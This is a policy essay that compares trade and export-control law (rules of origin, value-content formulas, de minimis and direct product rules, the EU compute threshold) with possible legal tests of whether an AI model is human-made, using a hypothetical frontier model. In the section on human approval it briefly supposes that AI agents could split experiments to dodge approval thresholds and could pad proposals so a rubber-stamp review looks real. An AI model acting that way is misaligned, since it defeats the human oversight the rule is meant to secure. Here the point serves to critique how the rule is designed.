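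A rule that disallowed AI-written code would be too strict to be useful, since it would classify every current frontier model as AI-made. A legislator might prefer a "recipe-forward" rule, modeled on yarn-forward, under which agents could collect the data and write the code but people would have to devise the recipe and direct all later training. The example model would fail this rule, assuming its recipe came largely from experiments that agents designed.

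Textile production suits this kind of rule because it runs in one direction. Mills spin yarn before weavers make it into cloth, and the cloth doesn't become yarn again. AI developers, however, work in loops. To choose a recipe, they train many small models and compare the results, so base weights from class 5 help to determine a recipe in class 4, which then produces larger base weights. If an agent trained 500 small models and a researcher picked a learning rate from the agent's chart, the researcher made the final choice of one setting, but the agent produced most of the evidence for it. The schedule provides no clear boundary between their contributions.

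A tolerance would also produce odd results. The agents' work on the example model cost $100 million at list price, exactly 10 per cent of the budget. Even if all of it went into the recipe, it would fall within USMCA's tolerance, though not NAFTA's. If the $300 million of compute for the agents' experiments counted too, the share would be 40 per cent and the model would fail under both. More seriously, a tolerance assumes that cheap inputs are unimportant, which is reasonable for $5 of wood in a $50 bowl but not for a good training recipe.

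### A rule requiring human approval

A process rule could name the human work directly, without any classes. One possible draft would be:

*A model counts as human-made if people chose the direction of the research and approved, in advance, every training run that cost more than 1 per cent of the development budget.*

This addresses the worry behind the 2026 bills more directly, and it would help define the phrase "on their own" in the reported summary of Khanna's bill. For the example model, any run above $10 million would need approval.

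Suppose agents at the developer propose 25 experiments at $12 million each, which together use up the $300 million. In one version, a senior researcher spends a day on each proposal, rejects several early drafts and has the agents redesign others. In another, an employee opens 25 one-page summaries, each ending with a recommendation to proceed, and approves them all in ten minutes. The developer's director has chosen the research direction by writing "make the next model better at science". Both versions satisfy the draft rule. The agents could also avoid the need for approval by splitting each experiment into two runs at $6 million, unless the rule counted related runs together.

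An approval is meaningful only if the person considered the proposal and could have refused it, and a signature doesn't show either. The chemical reaction rule doesn't have this weakness, because whether a reaction produces a new molecule doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking.

Developers could easily satisfy a rule that required outward signs of real review, such as a minimum reading time, written reasons or a record of refusals. Agents can write the reasons and include a few weak proposals for the employee to turn down. A high approval rate is also poor evidence of inattention, since a careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if the proposals were nearly always good.

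The customs definition of a simple operation is a better starting point. Clicking a button needs no special skill, so a rule could treat approval as a minor operation unless the approver had the skill to judge the experiment and used it. An inspector could ask the approver what the experiment was meant to find out, which result would have counted as a failure, and why the $12 million was better spent on it than on the alternatives. The employee from Friday afternoon would probably struggle with these questions. But interviews are slow and open to dispute, so the rule would lose much of the predictability that makes stage-by-stage rules attractive. Requiring disclosure of work that no person reviewed would help an inspector decide whom to interview.

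### The unfinished WTO list

In the international talks that Peterson cites as a failure, governments tried to agree on a worldwide list of non-preferential rules, product by product. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ran the programme and set a deadline of July 1998, three years after the work began. A technical committee under the World Customs Organization worked through the Harmonized System and passed its results to the WTO in May 1999, along with 486 issues that its members couldn't settle. By July 2002, according to the handbook, WTO delegates had resolved 348 of them, or 72 per cent. This is a better record than Peterson's account suggests, but the unresolved issues included the ones governments cared about most.

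Delegates disagreed about whether roasting coffee confers origin, whether turning milk into powder does, and whether meat comes from the country that raised the animal or the one that slaughtered it. They also disagreed about dyeing cloth, refining oil, and assembling machines and watches. A country that roasts coffee but can't grow it has an interest in roasting conferring origin, while a country that grows coffee has an interest in origin staying with the grower.

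Rules for machinery were particularly hard to agree on because some members wanted to measure added value and others wanted tariff shift rules. METI's *Rules of Origin*, a chapter from Japan's trade ministry, records Japan's objection that under a value test a machine's origin could change with exchange rates or wages even if the factory changed nothing. In 2006 the committee's chair proposed letting each importing country choose between the methods, which would have meant abandoning a common rule for machines. The committee suspended discussion of the proposal in 2007.

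Governments also disagreed about what the list was for. The WTO Agreement on Rules of Origin obliges members to apply the harmonised rules equally for all purposes, from "made in" marks to anti-dumping duties. METI explains that many governments wouldn't compromise on a product while it was unclear how the rules would affect other trade measures. A delegate who might accept a lenient rule for labelling shirts could reasonably refuse it if the same rule let exporters avoid anti-dumping duties.

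WCO News' *Tariff and Trade Affairs* (2018) described members' views as "extremely polarized" and reported that there had been no negotiations on the programme since April 2015. Each country still writes its own non-preferential rules, if it has any. A WTO note from May 2026, which SUFE reposted as *Members advance transparency work in rules of origin, explore trade facilitation links* (2026), counts 58 members that apply such rules, 61 that don't and 21 that haven't said.

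This history is stronger evidence about international agreement than about whether one country could write a list for AI. Countries regularly write origin rules for themselves and for small groups of trading partners, and their rules may be growing more alike. Inama compared seven trade agreements with the WTO's draft rules and found at least partial convergence on 60.3 per cent of 5,428 subheadings. He calls the results preliminary, and the figure includes subheadings where only a majority of the rules matched. Only 2.4 per cent converged fully, mostly products that few governments fight over, such as precious stones and wood. The rules still differed substantially on clothing and processed food.

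A schedule for AI would have perhaps seven classes, compared with thousands in the Harmonized System, which should make agreement easier. But every class would be as contentious as clothing is in trade negotiations, because an exclusion would hurt a developer that relies on agents for its recipes without affecting a rival that doesn't. Legislators could avoid one of the WTO's obstacles by writing separate lists for separate purposes.

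They would also have to keep revising the classes. Customs authorities get a new edition of the Harmonized System about every five years, and the 2022 edition included 351 sets of amendments, according to a later edition of WCO News' *Tariff and Trade Affairs*. AI methods change faster. A 2019 schedule might well have had no class for post-trained weights, because developers then usually released language models straight from the main training run.

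## Percentages of value added: measuring how much of a model is AI work

A value content rule for AI models could require human work to make up a set percentage of each model's cost. Legislators wouldn't need to write a schedule of development stages and revise it whenever methods changed. The rule also allows for both people and AI agents contributing to a model, so nobody has to identify one decisive step.

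Customs officers calculate the percentage with one of three formulas, in which "materials" means the parts and raw materials that go into the product:

- Build-down: (price − non-originating materials) ÷ price × 100
- Build-up: originating materials ÷ price × 100
- Net cost: (net cost − non-originating materials) ÷ net cost × 100

Net cost is what the producer spends on the product, minus certain items such as marketing, royalties and shipping. It leaves out profit, which the price includes.

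Suppose a Mexican factory sells a windscreen-wiper motor to a car company for $100, which breaks down as follows.

| Part of the price | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Foreign materials | 36 |
| North American materials | 24 |
| Factory labour and overhead | 20 |
| Marketing and royalties | 8 |
| Profit | 12 |

Build-down gives the motor 64 per cent North American content, because everything except the foreign materials counts as local. Build-up gives 24 per cent, though some agreements add local labour, other local costs and profit, which would bring it to 64. The net cost formula gives 55 per cent (44 ÷ 80), because the motor's net cost is $80. Negotiators allow for these differences when they set thresholds. For many goods, USMCA requires 60 per cent by build-down or 50 per cent by net cost, and the motor would pass under either formula.

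If the factory raised its price to $120 and changed nothing else, build-down content would rise from 64 to 70 per cent, since the extra profit counts as local value. Net cost content would stay at 55 per cent. The difference matters in the car industry because companies buy many parts from their own subsidiaries and can choose the price. For Canada's agreement with Costa Rica, the Government of Canada's *CCRFTA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2002) generally use build-down but use net cost for cars.

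### The North American car rules

A passenger car needs 75 per cent North American content to qualify for USMCA's tariff cut. The Embassy of Mexico's *Specific Rules of Origin* describes a gradual increase to this threshold from 62.5 per cent, calculated by net cost. On a car with a net cost of $30,000, the increase cuts the permitted foreign materials from $11,250 to $7,500. The three governments have disputed whether an engine that passes its own origin test counts as wholly North American, which can decide whether a car reaches 75 per cent.

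USMCA adds a labour value rule, which is the closest trade law comes to measuring who did the work. Plants that pay their production workers an average of at least $16 an hour must account for 40 per cent of a passenger car's value, or 45 per cent of a truck's. The rule applies plant by plant, so if a parts factory meets the wage floor, the car company can count the full price of its parts, including the steel and the factory's profit. Few Mexican car plants paid close to $16 when the countries signed the agreement, so the rule moved work toward the United States and Canada even though it mentions neither country.

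A car company can also earn up to 10 of the 40 points through what it pays North American staff for research, development and information technology. The American regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, call this a credit for "high-wage technology expenditures". The company can earn another 5 points by having a high-wage plant that assembles engines, transmissions or batteries. With both credits in full, the company in the $30,000 example would need $7,500 of parts and labour from high-wage plants instead of $12,000.

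All these figures still apply, although the agreement's future is in doubt. At its first six-year review, on 1 July 2026, the United States refused to extend it in its current form. Greenberg Traurig's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) explains that the rules of origin and the tariff cuts remain in force. Reviews will now take place every year until the countries reach a deal or the agreement expires in 2036, according to Thomson Reuters. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) records that American and Mexican negotiators had begun discussing the car rules in May. In an update of 29 November, ICPA's *Automotive* (2026), a tracker from an association of trade compliance professionals, listed the legal rule as unchanged. Its companion page, *Rules of Origin*, reported that a US demand for a country-specific content threshold, in addition to the regional one, remained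 in dispute.

The companion page also noted that qualifying had become less valuable for some Canadian producers. Since 22 August, the United States has charged a 50 per cent duty on certain Canadian goods whether or not they originate in North America. A company that would pay the same duty at 60 per cent has little reason to rearrange its production to reach 75 per cent.

It is uncertain whether the car rules achieved their purpose. USTR, the office that negotiates American trade deals, called them successful "to a certain degree" in its *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), but said the country had not met all its goals for factories and jobs. In February the US trade commission had opened an inquiry into the rules' economic effects and whether recent changes in technology had made them less relevant, according to Claims Journal's *US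 Trade Commission Launches Review of USMCA Automotive Rules of Origin* (2026).

### Five results for one model

Net cost is the natural formula for the example model because developers spend the money long before they sell anything. The budget contains no marketing or shipping, so the net cost is the full $1 billion. Treating AI work like foreign materials stretches the formula a little, since research is a service and the formula subtracts only materials. The threshold is 75 per cent human content, a figure borrowed from the car industry. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) mention that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement, but they don't suggest a percentage.

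The result depends on which costs count as AI work and what price they carry.

| Way of counting | Calculation (million dollars) | AI content | Human content | Passes 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at internal cost | 25 ÷ 925 | 2.7% | 97.3% | Yes |
| Agents at list price | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10.0% | 90.0% | Yes |
| Agents' share of research labour | 100 ÷ 350 | 28.6% | 71.4% | No |
| Agents at researchers' pay | 400 ÷ 1,300 | 30.8% | 69.2% | No |
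| Agents at list price, plus their experiments | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40.0% | 60.0% | No |

Internal cost is what the developer spends on chips and electricity to run the agents, assumed here to be $25 million. The research labour figure excludes compute and data and compares the agents with the people they work beside. The fourth row uses the developer's estimate that researchers would have charged $400 million for the agents' work. The last row adds the $300 million of compute for the agents' experiments.

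The measured AI content varies fifteenfold across the table, although the model and the way it was made stay the same. A developer facing a ban would argue for using internal cost, a regulator worried about self-improvement would argue for including the experiments, and each could defend the choice.

The share of research labour is probably the most useful of the five measures for the question behind the 2026 bills, because compute budgets grow for reasons unrelated to who does the research. If the developer spent an extra $300 million on a longer final training run, AI content at list price would fall from 10 to 7.7 per cent, while the agents' share of research labour would stay at 28.6 per cent. But the labour measure also has a price problem, and it leaves out the agents' control over $300 million of experiments.

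The table also follows the build-down approach by treating everything that isn't AI work as human, including $300 million of chips, data and electricity for the final run. This raises the human share in the same way that it made the wiper motor's profit count as North American. Under build-up, only the $250 million for researchers would count, and human content would be 25 per cent. No threshold near 75 would work with that formula, because even if the developer had used no agents and paid researchers $400 million to do the same work, people would have accounted for only $650 million out of $1,300 million, or 50 per cent.

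A version of the labour value rule might set a lower threshold, such as 40 per cent of the budget for human researchers. The example model would miss it by 15 percentage points, but the developer could pass by doubling every researcher's salary, which would bring human pay to $500 million in a budget of $1,250 million. The agents would still do the same share of the research. Car companies can also respond to their rule by raising wages, but higher wages are one of that rule's aims.

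### What a developer's own agents are worth

AI prices fall quickly, and a value content rule would treat cheaper AI work as a smaller AI contribution. If the agents on the example model became ten times cheaper and did the same work, their cost would fall from $100 million to $10 million and AI content would drop from 10 to 1.1 per cent. If the developer instead kept spending $100 million and got ten times as much work, AI content would stay at 10 per cent. Japan's objection to value tests was based on changes in exchange rates and wages, which rarely move tenfold.

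Even today's price is hard to determine, because the developer doesn't buy its agents from anyone. Customs officers have two established ways to handle missing or unreliable prices.

The first concerns sales between related firms. Duties are usually a percentage of the price, so a company that imports goods from a subsidiary can save money by setting a low price. Under the WTO's Customs Valuation Agreement, customs officers can accept that price if the relationship didn't influence it, which an importer can show by pointing to similar prices in sales to unrelated buyers. If officers reject the price, they work through a series of substitutes, including the price of identical or similar goods and a "computed value" made up of production costs plus a normal amount for overheads and profit. The Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020) address the same problem in value-content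 calculations, with a schedule on unacceptable transaction values.

For the example model, outside customers pay list price for the same agents, so this method supports the $100 million figure. Big customers usually negotiate discounts, though, and a regulator would have to decide whether to treat the developer as one. The method is weaker if the agents run on a model the developer has never released, as is often true of the leading companies' strongest models, because there is no outside price. A regulator would then fall back on an older model's price or on computed value. Under computed value, if overheads and profit added $15 million to the $25 million running cost, AI content would be 40 ÷ 940, or 4.3 per cent.

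Customs law also has a rule for things that importers supply to a factory free of charge, which American lawyers call assists. Suppose a shoe company pays a Vietnamese factory $20 a pair and lends it moulds that cost $50,000, enough to make 10,000 pairs. The price is artificially low because the factory didn't have to buy moulds, so customs officers add $5 a pair and charge duty on $25. Free engineering and design work counts as an assist too, if the importer had it done abroad and the factory needed it. (Design work done in the importing country doesn't count, so a sketch from Milan can raise the duty on American imports when the same sketch from Boston would not.)

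Under the rule on assists, a contribution can have value even when nobody bills for it. A developer therefore couldn't claim that its agents' work was worth nothing because one department got it free from another. But customs officers generally value an assist that the importer made itself at its production cost. For the example model, that would put the agents' work at $25 million and the AI content at 2.7 per cent. The two methods that officers would try first thus give answers that differ by a factor of almost four. Neither method helps with falling prices, because a cheaper agent has both a lower market price and a lower production cost.

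Valuing the agents' work at researchers' pay avoids that difficulty. If the agents became ten times cheaper, their work would still count as $400 million, and AI content would stay at about 31 per cent. If they did ten times as much work, AI content would rise to 82 per cent, whereas the list-price figure might not change.

The drawback is that the $400 million is hypothetical. No human researchers offered to do this work, and the developer would probably have left much of it undone at that price. An agent might try 200 settings for a minor part of the training code because each trial costs almost nothing. Pricing all 200 at a researcher's salary would exaggerate what they contributed. A legislator could require independent estimates, but estimators would disagree about how long a person would take, and their figures could easily fall on both sides of the threshold.

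### Measures that AI companies already publish

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on its agents that a value content rule might use. The first is in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

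OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its October figures. Median use had risen to $2,400 a day, and agents now ran for 5.7 workdays a day per researcher. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also found rapid recent growth in use at constant prices.

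Calculating AI content from the spending figures requires researchers' pay. Assuming a researcher costs OpenAI $4,000 a day, or about $1 million a year, the median researcher's agents made up 13 per cent of research labour costs in August and 37.5 per cent in October. A rule requiring 75 per cent human content would have classified the same job as human in August and AI in October. A full calculation would use total spending instead of the median, and would probably give a higher AI share because a minority of researchers use agents far more than the rest.

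The Rundown AI pointed out in an earlier article that OpenAI's public rates don't show what the company pays to run the agents. If it pays a quarter of the public price, as the developer does in the example, October's 37.5 per cent falls back to 13 per cent.

Measuring by running time gives a very different share. Agents worked 5.7 agent workdays for each researcher's day, or about 85 per cent of all the hours worked. This measure doesn't depend on prices, but it counts an hour an agent spends waiting for a program to finish the same as an hour a researcher spends deciding what to study. A faster agent would also appear to contribute less, because it would do the same work in less time.

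OpenAI's best-known figure is the success rate of agents on delegated tasks. Agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. These percentages don't measure AI content, because their denominator is the work researchers chose to delegate, which leaves out everything they kept for themselves. A laboratory that delegated only its ten easiest tasks could report 100 per cent. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

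The November report also includes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. If the example developer's managers felt the same way, they would give up $100 million of their $250 million in researchers' pay to keep their agents. That happens to match the agents' list price and is a quarter of the $400 million estimate. The survey is small and hypothetical, but it supports the suspicion that pricing agents at researchers' pay overstates their value.

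The spending figures would not show who had the important ideas. Staff interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about the main training run. Someone worried about self-improvement would want to know about that change, even though the computing time behind it might have cost only a few hundred dollars.

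Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a measure that comes closer to content in the customs sense, tracking how much AI research and development AI performs. By the company's index, its model Claude led 26 per cent of that work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, so it doesn't depend on list prices or shrink when agents get cheaper or faster.

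If the 26 per cent were treated as AI content, human content would be 74 per cent, one point short of the 75 per cent rule. That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the index, which relies partly on ratings that Claude generates. The index also covers the company's research as a whole, and the work behind a particular model could be well above or below the average. Because a task counts only if Claude leads it, Claude could do 45 per cent of every task and still score zero.

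Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler figure called the capital share, which is compute costs as a percentage of all research and development spending. They reason that companies will spend more on compute and less on people as AI takes over work from staff. Companies already have the numbers. For the example model, the two compute lines and the agents come to $700 million, or 70 per cent. But the figure is a poor measure of how much of the research AI did, because the developer would have needed most of that compute anyway. The extra $300 million for a longer training run would raise the capital share to 77 per cent while lowering AI content at list price. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that bigger training runs, changes in compute prices and waste can all raise the capital share, and recommend reading it alongside a breakdown of how companies use their compute.

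A regulator could also measure results instead of inputs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. This is a speed-up of 1.8 times, or a saving of about 45 per cent of the human time on that task. Because everyone had AI help, the result measures only how much better one model is than the other as an assistant. Estimating AI's full contribution would require a third group without any AI. Even then, a speed-up wouldn't divide neatly into a human share and an AI share, because each makes the other more productive.

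### The European compute threshold

The European Commission has already set a percentage for deciding when a company that changes an AI model becomes responsible for it. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it works. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider itself if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

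Accounts of the guidelines differ on how strict the one-third threshold is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes it as an "indicative criterion" for the underlying test, which is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). Under the second description, someone whose modification uses little compute but makes a model far more dangerous could still count as a provider.

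The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute, either from the hardware or from the model's structure. The structural estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments), and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses about 3 × 10^25 operations, so a modifier would become a provider if it used more than a third of that, or 10^25. A hospital that fine-tuned the whole model on a billion tokens would use a ten-thousandth of the original compute and stay far below the threshold. According to Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

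Under the European threshold, a modifier becomes a provider when it uses more than a third of the original compute, or a quarter of the combined total. The original developer's share is then below 75 per cent, the same threshold as in the car rule. The match is a coincidence, and the two rules have different effects. A car that falls below 75 per cent loses its origin altogether, while a modifier that crosses the European threshold takes on duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The European rule therefore divides responsibility between two companies.

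The threshold assigns legal duties to companies, whether people or agents did the work. It also applies only to downstream companies. Orrick notes that under the guidelines, later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer could therefore have its agents retrain its own model with ten times the original compute without triggering the threshold. The American bills focus mainly on this case.

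A legislator could still use operations as the unit, since a count of operations doesn't change when salaries rise or list prices fall. If a dollar buys the same amount of computing throughout the example model's budget, agents directed half of the $600 million spent on experiments and training, and the model would fail a rule that required people to direct 75 per cent. If the agents then found a way to run the same experiments with a third of the compute, their share would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the model would pass because its agents had become better at research.

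## Small shares of content, and products made with a controlled tool

Export control law has one rule for foreign products that contain controlled parts, the de minimis rule, and another for foreign products made with controlled technology or equipment, the direct product rule. The difference matters for AI because agents contribute much more to making a model than to anything a customer receives. A percentage of the budget doesn't show whether an agent's research is part of a model or only a means of making one.

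The United States has detailed versions of both rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods, software and know-how, and its authority can extend to products that foreign companies make and sell abroad if they contain American parts. Before March 1987, any amount of American content brought a foreign product under US rules. Allied governments objected strenuously, and the bureau introduced thresholds to settle the dispute, according to BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008).

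### Calculating the controlled share

The thresholds are in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, and the method of calculation is in BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*. A foreign manufacturer goes through four steps:

1. Identify the controlled content. An American part counts only if it would need a licence when sent, on its own, to the country where the finished product is going.
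2. Value that content at its fair market price in the country of production, which is usually what the manufacturer paid.
3. Divide by the fair market price of the finished product in the country of sale.
4. Compare the result with the threshold, which is 25 per cent for most destinations, 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones such as Iran, and zero for certain sensitive items.

A product at or below the threshold is exempt, unless a direct product rule covers it.

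Suppose a German company sells a laser scanner for $50,000. It contains an American image sensor worth $9,000 and an American circuit board worth $4,000. A close ally could buy either part without a licence. A country under tighter controls would need a licence for the sensor, and an embargoed country would need one for either part.

| Destination | Controlled content | Share of price | Threshold | Under US rules? |
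|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally | $0 | 0% | 25% | No |
| Country under tighter controls | $9,000 | 18% | 25% | No |
| Embargoed country | $13,000 | 26% | 10% | Yes |

The scanner is the same in all three rows, so its controlled content depends partly on who buys it. It also depends on the price. If the company cut that to $35,000, the share in the middle row would rise to 25.7 per cent and the scanner would fall under US rules.

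To be "incorporated" in a foreign product, an American part must be essential to how the product works, customarily included in its sale, and exported with it. Software can also count if it is "bundled", meaning that the seller has configured it for the product and ships the two together. BIS gives the example of a printer driver, which comes with the printer but runs on the buyer's computer. Only lightly controlled software can be bundled, because some more sensitive programs can improve the performance of sensitive equipment. American software is "commingled" when it is mixed into foreign software, and the same term applies to American technology mixed into foreign technology. In export control, "technology" means technical information, such as blueprints and manufacturing know-how.

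A company that wants to use the exemption for commingled technology must first send BIS a one-time report that describes the technology, gives its fair market value and explains how the company calculated that value. If BIS doesn't respond within 30 days, the company can rely on its calculation. BIS used to require the same report for software but dropped the requirement in 2008, after reviewing many reports and finding that companies were calculating correctly. It kept the report for technology because it had seen too few to judge, and because the value of technology is harder to calculate. AI contributions to research would also be hard to value, since much of what an agent contributes is know-how.

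### Why tools don't count as content

Under BIS's guidelines, technology and source code that a company uses to design or produce foreign goods or software do not count as incorporated in them. If the German company had designed its scanner using $3 million worth of American engineering know-how, every figure in the table would stay the same. The know-how would have shaped the whole product, but the buyer wouldn't receive it.

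Rules of origin treat tools in much the same way. Trade agreements call them indirect materials, a category that includes machines, moulds, fuel, electricity, lubricants and testing equipment. USMCA treats an indirect material as originating regardless of where it was made, and the EU's agreements disregard indirect materials when determining origin. Using a Japanese loom therefore doesn't make a Mexican mill's cloth any less Mexican. The category also includes catalysts, which make a chemical reaction possible but don't end up in the product.

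Rules of origin ignore tools mostly for practical reasons. A customs officer who counted the loom used to make a cloth would also have to ask where the loom's steel came from and which country's gas had generated the electricity. Tools can still matter for other purposes. For example, the moulds that a shoe company lends its supplier raise the duty on the shoes but don't affect the shoes' origin.

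If a law on AI-made models treated agents as indirect materials, the example model would have no AI content. Under USMCA's version of the rule, with people taking the place of the home country, the agents' $100 million of work would even count as human.

### Products of controlled technology

The direct product rule for advanced chips covers a foreign-made chip of a type on the control list if the chip is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if a factory made it with a "major component" that is the direct product of specified American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

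Suppose a South Korean factory makes an AI chip from a Korean design and tests it on a Dutch machine that was built using American technology on the list. The chip contains nothing American, so it would pass the de minimis rule at any threshold. The direct product rule still applies because of the testing machine. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American-designed equipment, so the rule covers almost every advanced chip.

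A rule this broad is workable because products that fall under US export controls don't automatically need a licence. BIS decides separately which products, destinations and buyers require one. In January 2025 it expanded the destinations covered by the chip rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The rule now applies to chips going anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its controls on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence requirements are narrower and cover certain groups of countries, including China. BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

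For a time, BIS also had a direct product rule for AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Weights produced abroad came under US rules if the developer had used controlled chips to train them. The rule also covered models that someone had later fine-tuned or compressed, and it set no minimum for the share of the work done on controlled chips.

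This rule comes closer than anything in customs law to classifying a model by the tool that made it, but the tool was a chip, and the rule applied regardless of whether people or agents designed the model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and states that BIS had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed the control-list class for model weights, which leaves nothing for the direct product rule for weights to cover.

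### China's 0.1 per cent threshold

China announced its own versions of both rules on 9 October 2025, for products containing rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and chip manufacturing. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, components and chip-making materials from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. For a $500 motor unit, that threshold is 50 cents, compared with $125 under a 25 per cent threshold.

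A second provision covered listed products that foreign factories made with Chinese technology for processing rare earths or manufacturing magnets. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the two provisions as Chinese counterparts of the American de minimis and direct product rules.

Neither provision has taken effect. Both were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the notice on 7 November as part of a trade truce with the United States. CIRS's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials* gives 10 November 2026 as the original end of the suspension. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension the day before that deadline by two months, to 10 January 2027. The 0.1 per cent threshold has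 therefore never been tested in practice, but it shows that a government can set a content threshold so low that it works almost like a ban on any content.

### Ingredients and tools in an AI laboratory

We can apply the test for incorporated content to AI assistance by asking what a developer delivers to its customers. Suppose the agents' $100 million of work on the example model divides as follows.

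| AI assistance | Million dollars | Does it reach the customer? | Ingredient or tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing filters and other code sold with the model | 5 | Yes | Ingredient |
| Generating training data | 10 | Only through its effect on the weights | Arguable |
| Writing training code | 25 | No | Probably a tool |
| Designing and running experiments | 60 | No | Tool |

If only the delivered code counts, AI content is 0.5 per cent of the budget. Adding the generated data raises it to 1.5 per cent, and the training code raises it to 4 per cent. Even if everything in the table counted, the total would be exactly 10 per cent, which is still exempt under the stricter of the two US percentage thresholds. The $300 million of compute for the agents' experiments is not delivered to the customer either.

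The de minimis rule would shrink these figures further, because it divides by the product's market value instead of its cost. For software, the manufacturer may include an estimate of all future sales in that value. If the developer expects to earn $5 billion from the model, the agents' entire $100 million falls to 2 per cent. If agents built two models in the same way, the one that sold better would have less AI content.

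Generated training data is the hardest case. It resembles an ingredient because it affects the content and style of a model's output, and the model can sometimes repeat passages from it word for word. But it also resembles a mould, which determines the shape of a shoe without becoming part of it. Under the three conditions for incorporation, the data would probably count as a tool, since customers don't normally receive it.

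Code could count as a tool or an ingredient, depending on where it runs. The program that trains a model stays in the laboratory, while the program that filters its answers may be part of the product. But many developers keep the whole system on their own computers and sell access to it over the internet. BIS has long held that foreigners who use software on an American server without downloading it don't receive an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from Wiley. Under an AI law that copied this approach, a model that customers only use remotely would count as having no ingredients, because nothing leaves the developer's servers.

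A new law might count more of the agents' work if it classed model weights as technology rather than software, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. The exclusion for design and production covers technology used to make goods or software, but it doesn't mention technology used to make other technology. For that case, the de minimis rule counts foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" controlled technology. A lawyer could therefore argue that the weights are drawn from what the agents learned in their experiments. The regulator would then have to put a price on those findings, the kind of valuation for which BIS still wants a report.

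An agent that chooses the experiments is arguably more than a tool, because it does a designer's job, whereas a loom doesn't choose the pattern it weaves. That is a good reason to count the agent's work. But a content rule counts only what becomes part of the product, so it excludes this work, as it would exclude the work of a human designer who stays in the laboratory.

A content rule might also change developers' behaviour in an unhelpful way. BIS worries that if its rules are too burdensome, foreign manufacturers will "design out" American parts and buy from someone else. A legislator worried about self-improvement would want developers to design out AI work. But a developer could lower its model's AI content by hiring people to write the training data and the delivered code, then moving its agents to research. The model would count as more human-made under the law, while agents took over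 the work that the sponsors of the 2026 bills fear most.

A direct product rule would have the opposite fault. Suppose a law covered any model whose developer had used an AI system as a major component of its laboratory, and counted testing equipment as the chip rule does. Developers commonly use one model to grade another's answers during training, and that alone could bring a model under the law, as could using an agent to write the training code. The law would cover nearly every current frontier model, and possibly a hospital's small diagnostic model if an AI assistant had written its training script. A law this broad would suit a reporting duty better than a ban.

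### A rule between the two

The American direct product rules limit their scope by combining conditions. In August 2026 the regulations contained eleven lettered groups of these rules, and most specify the tools, the products, and the destinations or buyers. A rule for AI could likewise specify which AI systems count as controlled tools and which new models are important enough to regulate.

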